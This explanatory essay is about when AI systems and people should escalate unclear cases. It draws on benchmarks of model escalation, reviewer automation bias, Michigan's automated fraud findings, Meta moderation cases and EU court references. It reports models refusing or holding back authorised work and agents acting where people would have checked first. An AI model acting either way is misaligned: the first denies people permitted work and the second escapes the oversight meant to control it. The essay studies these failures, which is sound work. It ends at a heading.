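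The person concerned may give an inaccurate account. *DLawBench* (2026) tests whether models can separate what legal clients believe from what they can prove, because clients often misunderstand which parts of their story matter. The person may also have an interest in giving a particular answer, as the worker obviously does in saying yes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) therefore tells customer-service agents to look facts up in the operator's records where they can, and any fact found there must be used over the customer's version.

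An operator can also correct a model that has followed the written policy but not done what the organisation requires. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses feedback to address this problem. A company that wrote its own policy is both operator and author, although its support desk may have no power to change the wording. The Colorado department did not write the state's statute, and a legislature will not answer questions about one worker's pay, so an official with delegated authority has to make the judgment, subject to appeal.

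Asking customers can't settle what a company's policy means. *DRIP-R* (2026) tests agents on real retail policies with clauses that have several valid readings. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that opposite actions were scored as correct under the same unclear clauses in a test of customer-service agents. One unclear point was whether an agent could suggest a cabin upgrade to get around a ban on changing a booking. The test's designers had avoided the question by having one simulated customer refuse the upgrade and another request it. The paper instead proposes adding a sentence to the policy that forbids agents from suggesting the upgrade unless the customer asks for it. This would also cover customers who have not mentioned an upgrade.

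## Evidence on escalating too much or too little

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the cost threshold for escalating, also measured the thresholds at which eight language models escalate when they aren't given one.

### Eight models and their thresholds

A smaller and a larger model from each of four families had to predict what people had done: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate the case to a human.

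Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700. This figure varied between cases, so the researchers could measure how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they called its implicit threshold. The last column below applies the cost formula in reverse to give the error cost at which that threshold would be correct.

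| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, if a review costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100 per cent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. No ratio of costs justifies that. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than its smaller counterpart. An organisation that upgrades to a bigger model from the same company could therefore see its reviewers' workload rise or fall sharply without changing any instructions.

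The researchers then removed the hint, so each model had to estimate its own accuracy. They compared its new escalation rate with the earlier results to infer the accuracy it seemed to assume. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini assumed an accuracy of 80 per cent on average and achieved 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 in one toxicity condition. Confidence also did not predict how often a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B assumed it was right 97 per cent of the time and still escalated heavily.

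### Telling a model what errors cost

In another test, the prompt stated that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should implement its answer only if the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice between implementing and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
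| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B, because it made the model's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. The results with more reasoning are less precise than the others because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice in almost every test, including on film ratings, which were not in its training data. When the researchers withheld the hint, it was right about 84 per cent of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to judge how likely it was to be wrong, so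 it made up the accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. Such a guess does little harm when an error costs 50 times as much as a review, because the model should then escalate nearly everything. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters, the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time.

These experiments measure how models respond to the risk of error. They can't show whether a model notices an indeterminate case, because each case has a single recorded answer. A hotel guest either cancelled or didn't, and there is no rule to interpret. Judging toxic comments is closer to the warden's work, but each comment also has only one label, even if the crowd-workers disagreed.

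A fifth dataset is closer to cases without a settled answer. It asks whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Six of the models were tested on these dilemmas, and each escalated between 68 and 100 per cent of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no objectively correct answer. However, five of the six had high thresholds on the other tasks too. The exception, Qwen3.5-9B, escalated 68 per cent of the dilemmas with an accuracy of 61 per cent, although it usually acted at that level of accuracy on other tasks. Something besides the chance of error seems to have led it to escalate, but that may have been the prospect of deaths rather than the lack of a correct answer.

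### Agents that must decide when to ask

By late 2026 these eight models were small or old. Several newer benchmarks test agents, models that act through tools such as email and code editors. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps made by removing, blurring or contradicting information the agent needed. The agent could ask a simulated human questions, but the human answered only those that addressed one of the gaps. The table gives the percentage of gaps that each agent never asked about and the percentage of its questions that addressed no gap.

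| Model | Gaps missed, databases | Needless questions, databases | Gaps missed, programming | Needless questions, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 44.7 | 76.5 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3 | 45.7 | 73.0 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8 | 45.7 | 65.4 | 73.7 |

Every agent asked both too little and too much. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, missed about two-thirds of the gaps in the programming tasks, and nearly three-quarters of the questions it asked there were useless. The agents completed 67 to 91 per cent of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they were given all the information at the start, but only 1 to 39 per cent when they had to ask for it.

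Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model missed fewer gaps and asked fewer useless questions. Training on database tasks improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa.

Agents have improved a great deal since those tests in April 2026. In December, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with a score of 80, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 for GPT-5.4. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks completed, which doesn't measure how many needless questions the newer agents ask.

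Every gap in this benchmark also has exactly one correct resolution. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The wording is vague, as a rule's can be, but the simulated human already has a number for "quick", whereas no official has a ready answer about the bicycle.

Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found the opposite problem with another benchmark, *SteerBench-Work*. They gave 30 model configurations 106 cases, each describing an action that an agent was about to take and the evidence for and against it. The models held back 28.1 per cent of authorised actions but allowed only 1.0 per cent of unsafe ones. They did especially badly on cases that resembled a famous scandal but had the facts reversed. For example, all 30 configurations blocked a credit-limit increase that resembled a controversy over Apple's credit card, even though signed fairness checks had already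 cleared it. Serdar and Mertayak acknowledge that the authorised cases may have been harder than the unsafe ones.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the conflicting results. Ten models read 156 scenarios, such as a request to clean up a downloads folder, and decided whether to take a proposed action or check with the user first. They acted in 20 to 59 per cent of the cases where most human annotators would not have, and held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the cases where most annotators would have acted. Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging proposed actions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent.

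Serdar and Mertayak's models only judged actions, while Trinh and colleagues' agents had to do the work, so we might expect Serdar and Mertayak's models to look more cautious. But the two parts of Pochampally's experiment differed in several ways, and it is unclear which difference caused the drop. Whatever the cause, an organisation that tests its warden by asking "should this case go to the town hall?" may overestimate how often the warden will send such cases when it is doing the job.

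Models do much better when they have written rules for when to ask. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit rules averaged at least 97 per cent accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a customer-service agent at the bank NatWest. The agent hands a conversation to a human when, for example, the customer wants to stop or shows signs of vulnerability. In the bank's own tests, over 90 per cent of the agent's handoffs were appropriate, and it made over 90 per cent of the handoffs it should have.

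A town hall could likewise tell its warden to refer every case involving a mobility aid, but it could not foresee every case worth referring. People may also disagree about which requests are unnecessary. Pochampally's three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

### What a review costs

The cost threshold treats the burden of a review as fixed, but that burden grows when many cases compete for the same reviewer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents whose questions wait for one person. An agent that finds an answer by itself spares the person an interruption and leaves more attention for the other agents. The paper proves that an agent with nothing else to do should count its failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. It also finds that when an agent has more work it can do without the answer, it may be better to ask sooner, presumably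 because the agent can keep working while it waits.

The delay can grow quickly. Suppose an official can review 20 cases a day on average, and cases arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from referral to decision is 1 / (20 − *n*) days, where *n* is the average number of cases that arrive per day. At 10 cases a day, the wait is a tenth of a day. At 18 it is half a day, and at 19 a full day. At 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit. One needless referral a day could therefore double the wait for everyone, including the people whose cases needed an official.

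For someone who has lost a job, such a delay can mean weeks without money. Afane and colleagues describe how American unemployment offices were overwhelmed by claims during the pandemic, mainly because staff could not establish the facts fast enough. Agencies that rely on staff may miss payment deadlines, but agencies that automate may break rules that require human judgment. The detailed prompts that made GPT-5.2 withhold decisions on complete benefit claims would add to such a backlog.

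### Reviewers who approve by habit

Frequent requests can also make reviewers less careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of its requests to run a command. Most commands are safe, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the organisers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

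The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing these requests with its own automated check. Still, if a reviewer's attention falls this steeply, escalating more can mean the reviewer catches fewer mistakes. For example, a reviewer who stops 17 per cent of 100 dangerous commands stops 17, while one who stops 5 per cent of 300 stops only 15.

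The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they evidently do not approve everything by reflex. When users review a plan, they assess a whole approach, while a permission request usually concerns one routine step. This suggests the town hall would pay more attention to a few referrals that each set out a real question than to a stream of requests to confirm the warden's answer.

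Reviewers also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have observed it in people using AI for medical diagnosis and other decisions, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect. So if the warden refers the bicycle with the note "probably a vehicle", the official may just agree. Presenting the competing readings without a recommendation might reduce this risk, though none of these studies tested that.

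*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies that rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can comply by having an employee approve every output without reading it. Others let officials override the algorithm, but officials often use this discretion badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake, detaining defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

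A third group of policies requires "meaningful" oversight by people who understand the system and weigh other evidence. Green cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations and automation bias persisted after training. Green argues that all these policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors from the agency's leaders to front-line staff with little power.

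Green also cites contrary evidence from a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The critique mostly concerns people who check an algorithm's recommendation. An official who receives an open question has no recommendation to approve, so automation bias should be weaker, unless the model's description of the case favours one answer.

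Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses an algorithm. A town hall could gather such evidence by slipping some cases with known answers into the officials' queue and counting how many they get right.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had the opposite failure on a large scale. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used MiDAS, a computer system that was not a language model, to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties, often without human involvement. Afane and colleagues say it falsely accused over 20,000 people, while Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, says about 40,000. Carr also repeats a widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent, which came from an initial state review, according to Michigan Public's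 *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first decided the case | Findings | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
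| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had therefore often decided whether someone intended fraud when payment records alone could not establish this.

The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of what the investigators contributed. Taken at face value, the gap means that referring a case reduced the chance of a wrong finding by 41 percentage points. Referral would then have been worthwhile if it cost less than 41 per cent of the harm done by a false accusation. Carr describes garnished wages, repossessed cars, foreclosed homes and bankruptcies. Claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, and the agency also had to refund $20.8 million. By any plausible estimate,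 a review would have cost far less than 41 per cent of this harm.

Even so, the agency reversed nearly half the findings that had gone to an investigator. The main reason, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), was that the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. It had done this in 72 per cent of the reversed cases that had some staff involvement. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of its 13 weeks, including those in which they claimed benefits.

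Sending more of these cases to staff would not have corrected the error if the staff accepted the same method. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the method. If someone had asked the department at the start whether quarterly wages could prove that a person worked in a particular week, one answer could have prevented thousands of false findings.

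## Escalation in content moderation

A social media company writes its own rules, so it has to create an authority to ask what a rule allows, whereas an unemployment agency can ask the department above it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has built several levels of review for this purpose and has published a good deal about how they work.

### From the classifier to the Oversight Board

Machines now make most content moderation decisions, according to the 2024 *AI and Automation Paper* from the Oversight Board, an outside body of 21 human rights experts that reviews Meta's decisions. In the usual process, described in Meta's *How review teams work*, AI systems remove a large amount of violating content, often before anyone sees it. When the software misses something or "needs more input", the post goes to one of Meta's thousands of reviewers, who can escalate it to specialists.

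| Stage | Who decides | What they can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | AI systems | Rules that Meta applies at scale |
| Review queue | Reviewers | The same rules, with internal guidance |
| Escalation | Policy specialists | Also exceptions that Meta reserves for escalated posts |
| External review | The Oversight Board | Meta's rules and values, and international human rights law |

Meta gives possible bullying as an example of a post that needs human review, since bullying often depends on the relationship between the people involved. Such posts are hard to judge because facts are missing, not because the rule is incomplete, and a specialist may have no more information about the relationship than the software has.

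Users can appeal to the Board, and Meta can refer cases to it. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations about the rules.

The exceptions in the third row matter most for unclear cases. One of them, the newsworthiness allowance, lets a rule-breaking post stay up if its public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Meta reserves such judgments for specialists because it doubts that software, or even ordinary reviewers, could make them consistently across billions of posts. The drawback is that a reviewer can follow the simple rule correctly and never learn that an exception might apply.

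### A torn passport

In August 2025 a leading German news agency posted a photograph of a torn Russian passport on Facebook. Its owner, a dual citizen whom Russia had convicted of treason and later released in a prisoner swap, had ripped it up at a press event. The page with his personal details was visible, and Meta's privacy rule forbids posting passport numbers, including one's own. The Oversight Board's *Showing Passport Biodata in News Reporting* describes the sequence of reviews.

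1. Within hours, a classifier that looks for harmful posts likely to spread flagged the photograph, but Meta's system did not prioritise it for human review.
2. Two hours later, a second classifier, which looks for the most viral potential violations, flagged it and put it in the review queue.
3. Several reviewers found that it broke the privacy rule.
4. Meta's cross-check programme, which gives extra review to posts by media outlets and other high-profile users, sent it to policy specialists.
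5. The specialists kept it up under the newsworthiness allowance.
6. Meta referred the case to the Board and asked whether the rule "should be more flexible", especially for protests. The Board took the case in January 2026, according to Meta's *Passport Biodata Shown in News Reporting* (2026).

The post reached the specialists because of who published it. If an ordinary user had posted the same photograph, cross-check would not have applied, and the reviewers' finding might well have been final.

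Nobody doubted that the picture showed a passport's details. Under the rule, Meta may allow private information that has become public through news coverage, and Meta mentioned this in its reasons. But the Board read the rule as having no exceptions and found that the post broke it. The case resembles Fuller's truck on a pedestal, where the rule's words seem to cover the object but its purpose may not. A model that searched the rule for vague words would probably have found nothing to escalate.

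The Board then split over whether to keep the post up. The majority gave weight to the owner's choice to make his protest public, and reasoned that the Russian authorities already had his details. The minority thought that criminals could still use his details for fraud, and that the agency could have reported the protest without showing them. This final stage produced a binding decision with reasons on both sides, but it did not resolve the disagreement.

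The Board also recommended an exception for adults who post their own details as political speech. That exception would not cover this photograph, because a news agency posted it. A similar news report would again need a newsworthiness allowance, and Meta granted only 44 of those between June 2024 and June 2025.

### When specialists see the post and still get it wrong

In November 2025 an Indian news organisation posted a video of a woman confronting a man who had tried to grope her on a bus. Meta removes images of non-consensual sexual touching, but specialists can make an exception for posts that raise awareness without "entertainment or sensational context". Reviewers examined the post three times, and both they and policy specialists judged that it broke the rule. Meta reversed that judgment only after the Board selected the case.

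The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) notes that Meta had not defined "sensational context", even in its internal guidance. The specialists had the authority to apply the exception but no agreed account of what it meant. Nothing in the decision suggests that they reported the missing definition to the people who write the policy.

The same decision covers a video from Brazil in which a man on a bus touches himself through his clothes. The Board found the opposite problem in this case. Meta recognises in its public rule that survivors need to share their experiences, but its internal guidance was so strict that, in the Board's view, reviewers had to remove the video. A rule can therefore seem to the public to leave room for judgment when the reviewer applying it has none, and so has no reason to feel any doubt.

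Even reviewers who have reason to doubt may not escalate. In another case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it encourages reviewers to escalate when in doubt, but none had escalated the post. The Board called this "a systemic breakdown". Gizmodo reported that six of seven human moderators made the wrong decision in a case about posts from the American abortion debate. Meta could not say why because it does not require reviewers to record their reasons, so nobody can tell whether the six misread the posts or understood the rule differently from the Board.

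### Language models join the review teams

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation and more on advanced AI. It had recently begun testing tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In a statement that RTÉ quoted, Meta said the new systems would take on work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales.

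Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports early test results. Each day, one system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80 per cent. The systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta's earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

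These are large improvements, but they mostly concern posts that are hard to find rather than hard to judge. A fake login page, for example, should clearly be removed once someone recognises it. Before using each system, Meta also compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers would disagree about a post, the system's score on it depends on whose answer Meta counts as correct.

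Meta says that people will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Reserving those decisions for people is sensible, but it can miss cases that the rules don't settle. A comment that only 60 people have seen can be such a case, and the system that sorts content may not classify it as complex or high-impact.

### Predicting which comments divide people

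A platform could instead try to predict which posts people would disagree about. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a system that does this for online comments. They used a public collection of comments from 2015 to 2017 and kept those that at least ten people had rated, which gave them about 316,000 for training and 39,000 for testing. They scored disagreement as

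*d* = 1 − 2 × |*a* − 0.5|,

where *a* is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If nine out of ten did, the score is 0.2. If six did, it is 0.8.

The system uses a small language model, DistilBERT, trained to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much people disagree about it. Conformal prediction then turns the first prediction into a set of possible labels and the second into a range. The system sends a comment to a human moderator if the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", or if the top of the range exceeds a limit that the moderator chooses. The ranges were wide even in one of the better versions, where they spanned about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a predicted disagreement of 0.5 could have a range of 0.18 to 0.82.

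A plain toxicity classifier, flagging comments only when it was unsure of the label, found at most about 45 per cent of the contested ones. Predicting disagreement directly made it possible to find 85 per cent, but the better versions then also flagged about 56 per cent of the comments that were not contested. Suppose that 200 comments out of 1,000 are contested. The moderators would receive 170 of those and 448 others, so nearly three-quarters of their queue would not need them. (One variant found 95 per cent and flagged only 40 to 43 per cent of the rest. However, its ranges contained the true score just 79 per cent of the time, when they should have done so 90 per cent of the time.)

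The false alarms might be rarer on a real platform, where most comments are plainly harmless. Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with many ratings, which left them with mostly comments that divided raters to some degree, and they acknowledge that they did not test a more typical mix. Their raters also judged toxicity in general, usually without seeing the surrounding conversation. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing context or carelessness, and it is weak evidence of whether any particular platform's rule is unclear.

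Newer research with larger models has often tried to remove the doubt instead of passing it to a human. *CHAIRO* (2026) observes that even the best language models struggle with vague moderation criteria and do much better with precise rules. It trains a model to generate cases analogous to each post, and a second module writes an explicit rule from what the post and those cases have in common. The model is then trained again to use such rules in its reasoning. This makes sense if the platform's policy already settles how to handle the post and the new rule only spells out the answer. If the policy doesn't settle it, the system has in effect drafted new policy, and the moderators may see only a confident answer.

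### Huang's case for leaving hard posts to people

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers have focused too much on whether models make accurate decisions. Accuracy is a sensible goal for easy posts, which users want handled correctly and fast, but reasonable people disagree about the correct decision on hard ones. Huang notes that 26 of the 43 free speech cases the US Supreme Court decided in 20 years had dissents. Dworkin would reply that a dissent does not prove there was no right answer. Huang thinks a good explanation and a fair chance to take part can make a decision on a hard post acceptable to the losing side.

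Huang lists four conditions that can make a post hard. They call for different kinds of help, as the last column suggests.

| Condition | Huang's example | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Complex facts | "Cheesehead" can mean an American football fan or be an old slur against the Dutch | The speaker's intent and audience |
| A vague rule | Meta removed a quotation wrongly attributed to Goebbels under a ban on "praise" or "support" for dangerous people, without giving examples of either | A definition |
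| Competing rules | The photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack is both child nudity and historical evidence | A ranking of the rules |
| Text against purpose | Meta removed a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot", as its rules required, but the Board found this contrary to Meta's values | Authority to depart from the text |

Whether a post is a hard case also depends on the rule being applied. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which classifies sample posts under German law, treats a post that calls foreigners parasites and demands their expulsion as a hard case of incitement to hatred. The same post would probably be easy to classify under a platform rule against comparing people to vermin.

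Huang proposes that language models screen out the easy posts and trained experts decide the hard ones. Models would help the experts by supplying background, drafting explanations and talking with users who want to contest a decision. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) adopts the same division of labour.

The proposal depends on how well the screening identifies hard posts. Huang suggests treating a post as hard if the model's confidence is low, or if the model and a human moderator disagree about it. Low confidence is a weak signal, since a model can be confident about a text that divides judges, and the plain classifier's uncertainty missed more than half of the contested comments. Disagreement with a moderator may be a better signal, but a person has to look at every post screened this way.

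Using models to explain people's decisions is risky too. Huang cites research in which models wrote good explanations when given the human's decision. If the human recorded no reasons, as at Meta, the model has to invent them. The explanation might convince a user, but it would not tell them why they lost, and in an appeal they would be arguing against reasons that nobody had held.

### The volume problem

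The most practical objection to Huang's proposal is the number of posts. In its advisory opinion on cross-check, the Oversight Board reported that Meta was then making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. Suppose 1 per cent of those posts are contested. According to Huang, ordinary reviewers spend about 10 to 30 seconds on a post. The table shows how many people working eight hours a day would be needed to keep up, depending on how long each review takes and how well the screening works.

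| What reaches people | Posts a day | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the contested posts | 1 million | 20 seconds | About 700 |
| Only the contested posts | 1 million | 30 minutes | 62,500 |
| 85% of contested posts and 56% of the rest | 56 million | 20 seconds | About 39,000 |

A company with thousands of reviewers could handle the workload in the first row. But while a reviewer can pick an answer in 20 seconds, that is too little time to hear from the user and write a reasoned decision, as Huang wants for hard posts. The third row uses the error rates from Villate-Castillo and colleagues' system. It is probably too pessimistic for ordinary posts, but it shows that false alarms can create far more work than the contested posts.

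Platforms already leave some reports unread. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) described a message telling users that Meta could not review their report because it had received so many. In one case before the Oversight Board, a post that mocked a woman's serious injury broke Meta's rules but went nearly two years without human review, although a user had reported it.

Huang anticipates part of this problem and suggests using language models to screen only posts that users have appealed or that older software has marked as uncertain. This would cut the cost, but a user who does not know that a rule is open to interpretation has little reason to appeal.

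A platform could save more time by escalating questions instead of posts. If 10,000 posts raise the same doubt about "sensational context", one definition could settle most of them. Meta already does something similar on a small scale. It applied six of its 44 newsworthiness decisions more widely across its platforms. The Board's recommendations can also change a rule for everyone. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of them, though not always by accepting them (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Grouping posts works less well for cases like the torn passport, where the decision depended on who had arranged the publicity and what risks he faced.

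### Unclear cases that leave no record

All this evidence comes from cases that a user appealed or Meta referred to the Board, so it shows how escalation can fail but not how often it does. If a classifier removes a borderline post and the user doesn't appeal, Meta records the removal as correct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that once a model has forced a borderline case into a definite label, the ambiguity is no longer visible.

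Official statistics have the same limitation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their use of automation and their handling of complaints, and it gives users a right to an explanation and an appeal. A low reversal rate might mean either that the rules are clear or that the people who hear appeals read the rules the same way as the people who made the first decision, as happened with the Indian video until the Board took it up. A high rate could come from careless reviewers applying a clear rule. Social Media Today similarly noted that Meta's enforcement figures for early 2025 covered what Meta had acted on but not what it had missed.

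To measure the unclear cases, a platform would have to look for them among posts that nobody had flagged. It could draw a random sample of automatic decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, and give each one to several reviewers who cannot see the original outcome. The reviewers would need the option of marking both answers as acceptable, and would have to write down their reasons. If 1 per cent of a sample of 10,000 were contested, specialists would have 100 posts, few enough to discuss each one properly.

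## How courts refer unclear rules to a higher authority

Courts had to deal with unclear rules long before platforms did. In several legal systems, a judge who doubts what a rule means can refer the question to a higher authority, and sometimes must. These schemes are the nearest thing to a long experiment in escalation, although nobody designed them as one and they differ in many ways besides their referral rules.

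| Scheme | What triggers a question | Who answers | Delay | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union references | A national court's doubt about EU law | The EU's own courts | About 17 months | Top courts call doubtful rules obvious |
| Certified questions, United States | A point of state law that decides a federal case and that no precedent controls | The state's highest court | Nine months in the case below | Federal courts seldom ask, and lawsuits grow longer |
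| Referral to the legislature, France, from 1790 | A judge's doubt, or repeated conflict between courts | The legislature, later the government | No fixed limit | Judges avoided decisions, and politicians settled lawsuits |
| Referral to a commission, Prussia, until 1798 | A judge's doubt | A law commission | No fixed limit | Trials stalled |
| Advance tax rulings | A taxpayer's request, usually before a transaction | The tax authority | Often months | Secret, favourable deals |
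| Protocol 16 opinions | A top court's question about human rights law | The European Court of Human Rights | About six months for the first | The court that asked may ignore the answer |

### The duty to ask Luxembourg

EU law applies in 27 countries, whose courts could easily interpret the same words differently. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union therefore lets any national court ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what a provision means. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed must ask. The referring court pauses its case, sends the question, and then decides the dispute itself, following the answer.

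Taken literally, this duty would send every point of EU law to Luxembourg. The Court of Justice limited it in 1982, in a case known as CILFIT. Italian wool importers were contesting a health inspection charge, and part of the dispute was whether wool counted as an "animal product" under a European regulation. The Italian health ministry thought the answer too obvious to need a reference. The Court of Justice held that a final court need not refer a question in three situations:

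- the answer could not affect the outcome;
- the Court of Justice has already interpreted the provision;
- the correct answer is "so obvious as to leave no scope for any reasonable doubt".

To meet the last condition, a judge who finds the answer obvious must also be convinced that courts in the other member states and the Court of Justice would find it equally obvious. Establishing that a rule is this clear can take as much work as interpreting it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Application of the Cilfit case-law by national courts or tribunals* (2019) lists what is involved. The judge should compare the language versions, which are all equally authentic, check whether a term has a special meaning in EU law, and read the provision in light of its context and aims.

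Many lawyers thought these demands unrealistic. According to Verfassungsblog's *In the Courts the CJEU does not Trust?* (2021), Michal Bobek, one of the advocates general who advise the judges, urged the Court to loosen them in *Consorzio Italian Management*, a dispute over a cleaning contract for Italian railway stations. The Court largely refused. It added, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), that the mere possibility of reading a provision in several ways does not create reasonable doubt. But a final court must be particularly vigilant if it learns that other courts have actually read the provision differently. A warden could use the same distinction, since a model can invent a second reading of almost any rule, while a reading that competent people have adopted is better evidence that the rule is unclear.

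The 2021 judgment also requires a final court that does not refer a question to show which exception applies. *Remling* (2026), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered that duty for a court with a heavy caseload. The Dutch authorities had refused a residence permit to a Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch, because he already held one in Spain. The Dutch Council of State, the final court for such cases, wanted to dismiss his appeal with a standard paragraph, as national law allowed. Its immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits between 2020 and 2023, 85 per cent of them with only summary reasons. The Council argued that explaining every refusal to refer would take too much time.

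The Court of Justice held that when a party relies on EU law, a final court that does not refer the question must give specific reasons, even if nobody has asked for a reference. How much it must write depends on which exception to the duty to refer it applies. A short explanation will usually do if the question is irrelevant, and a citation may be enough if the Court has already answered the same question. A judge who calls the answer obvious generally has to say more, including why other final courts would agree. The judge may also adopt a lower court's reasons if they cover this point.

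### How many questions, and how long they take

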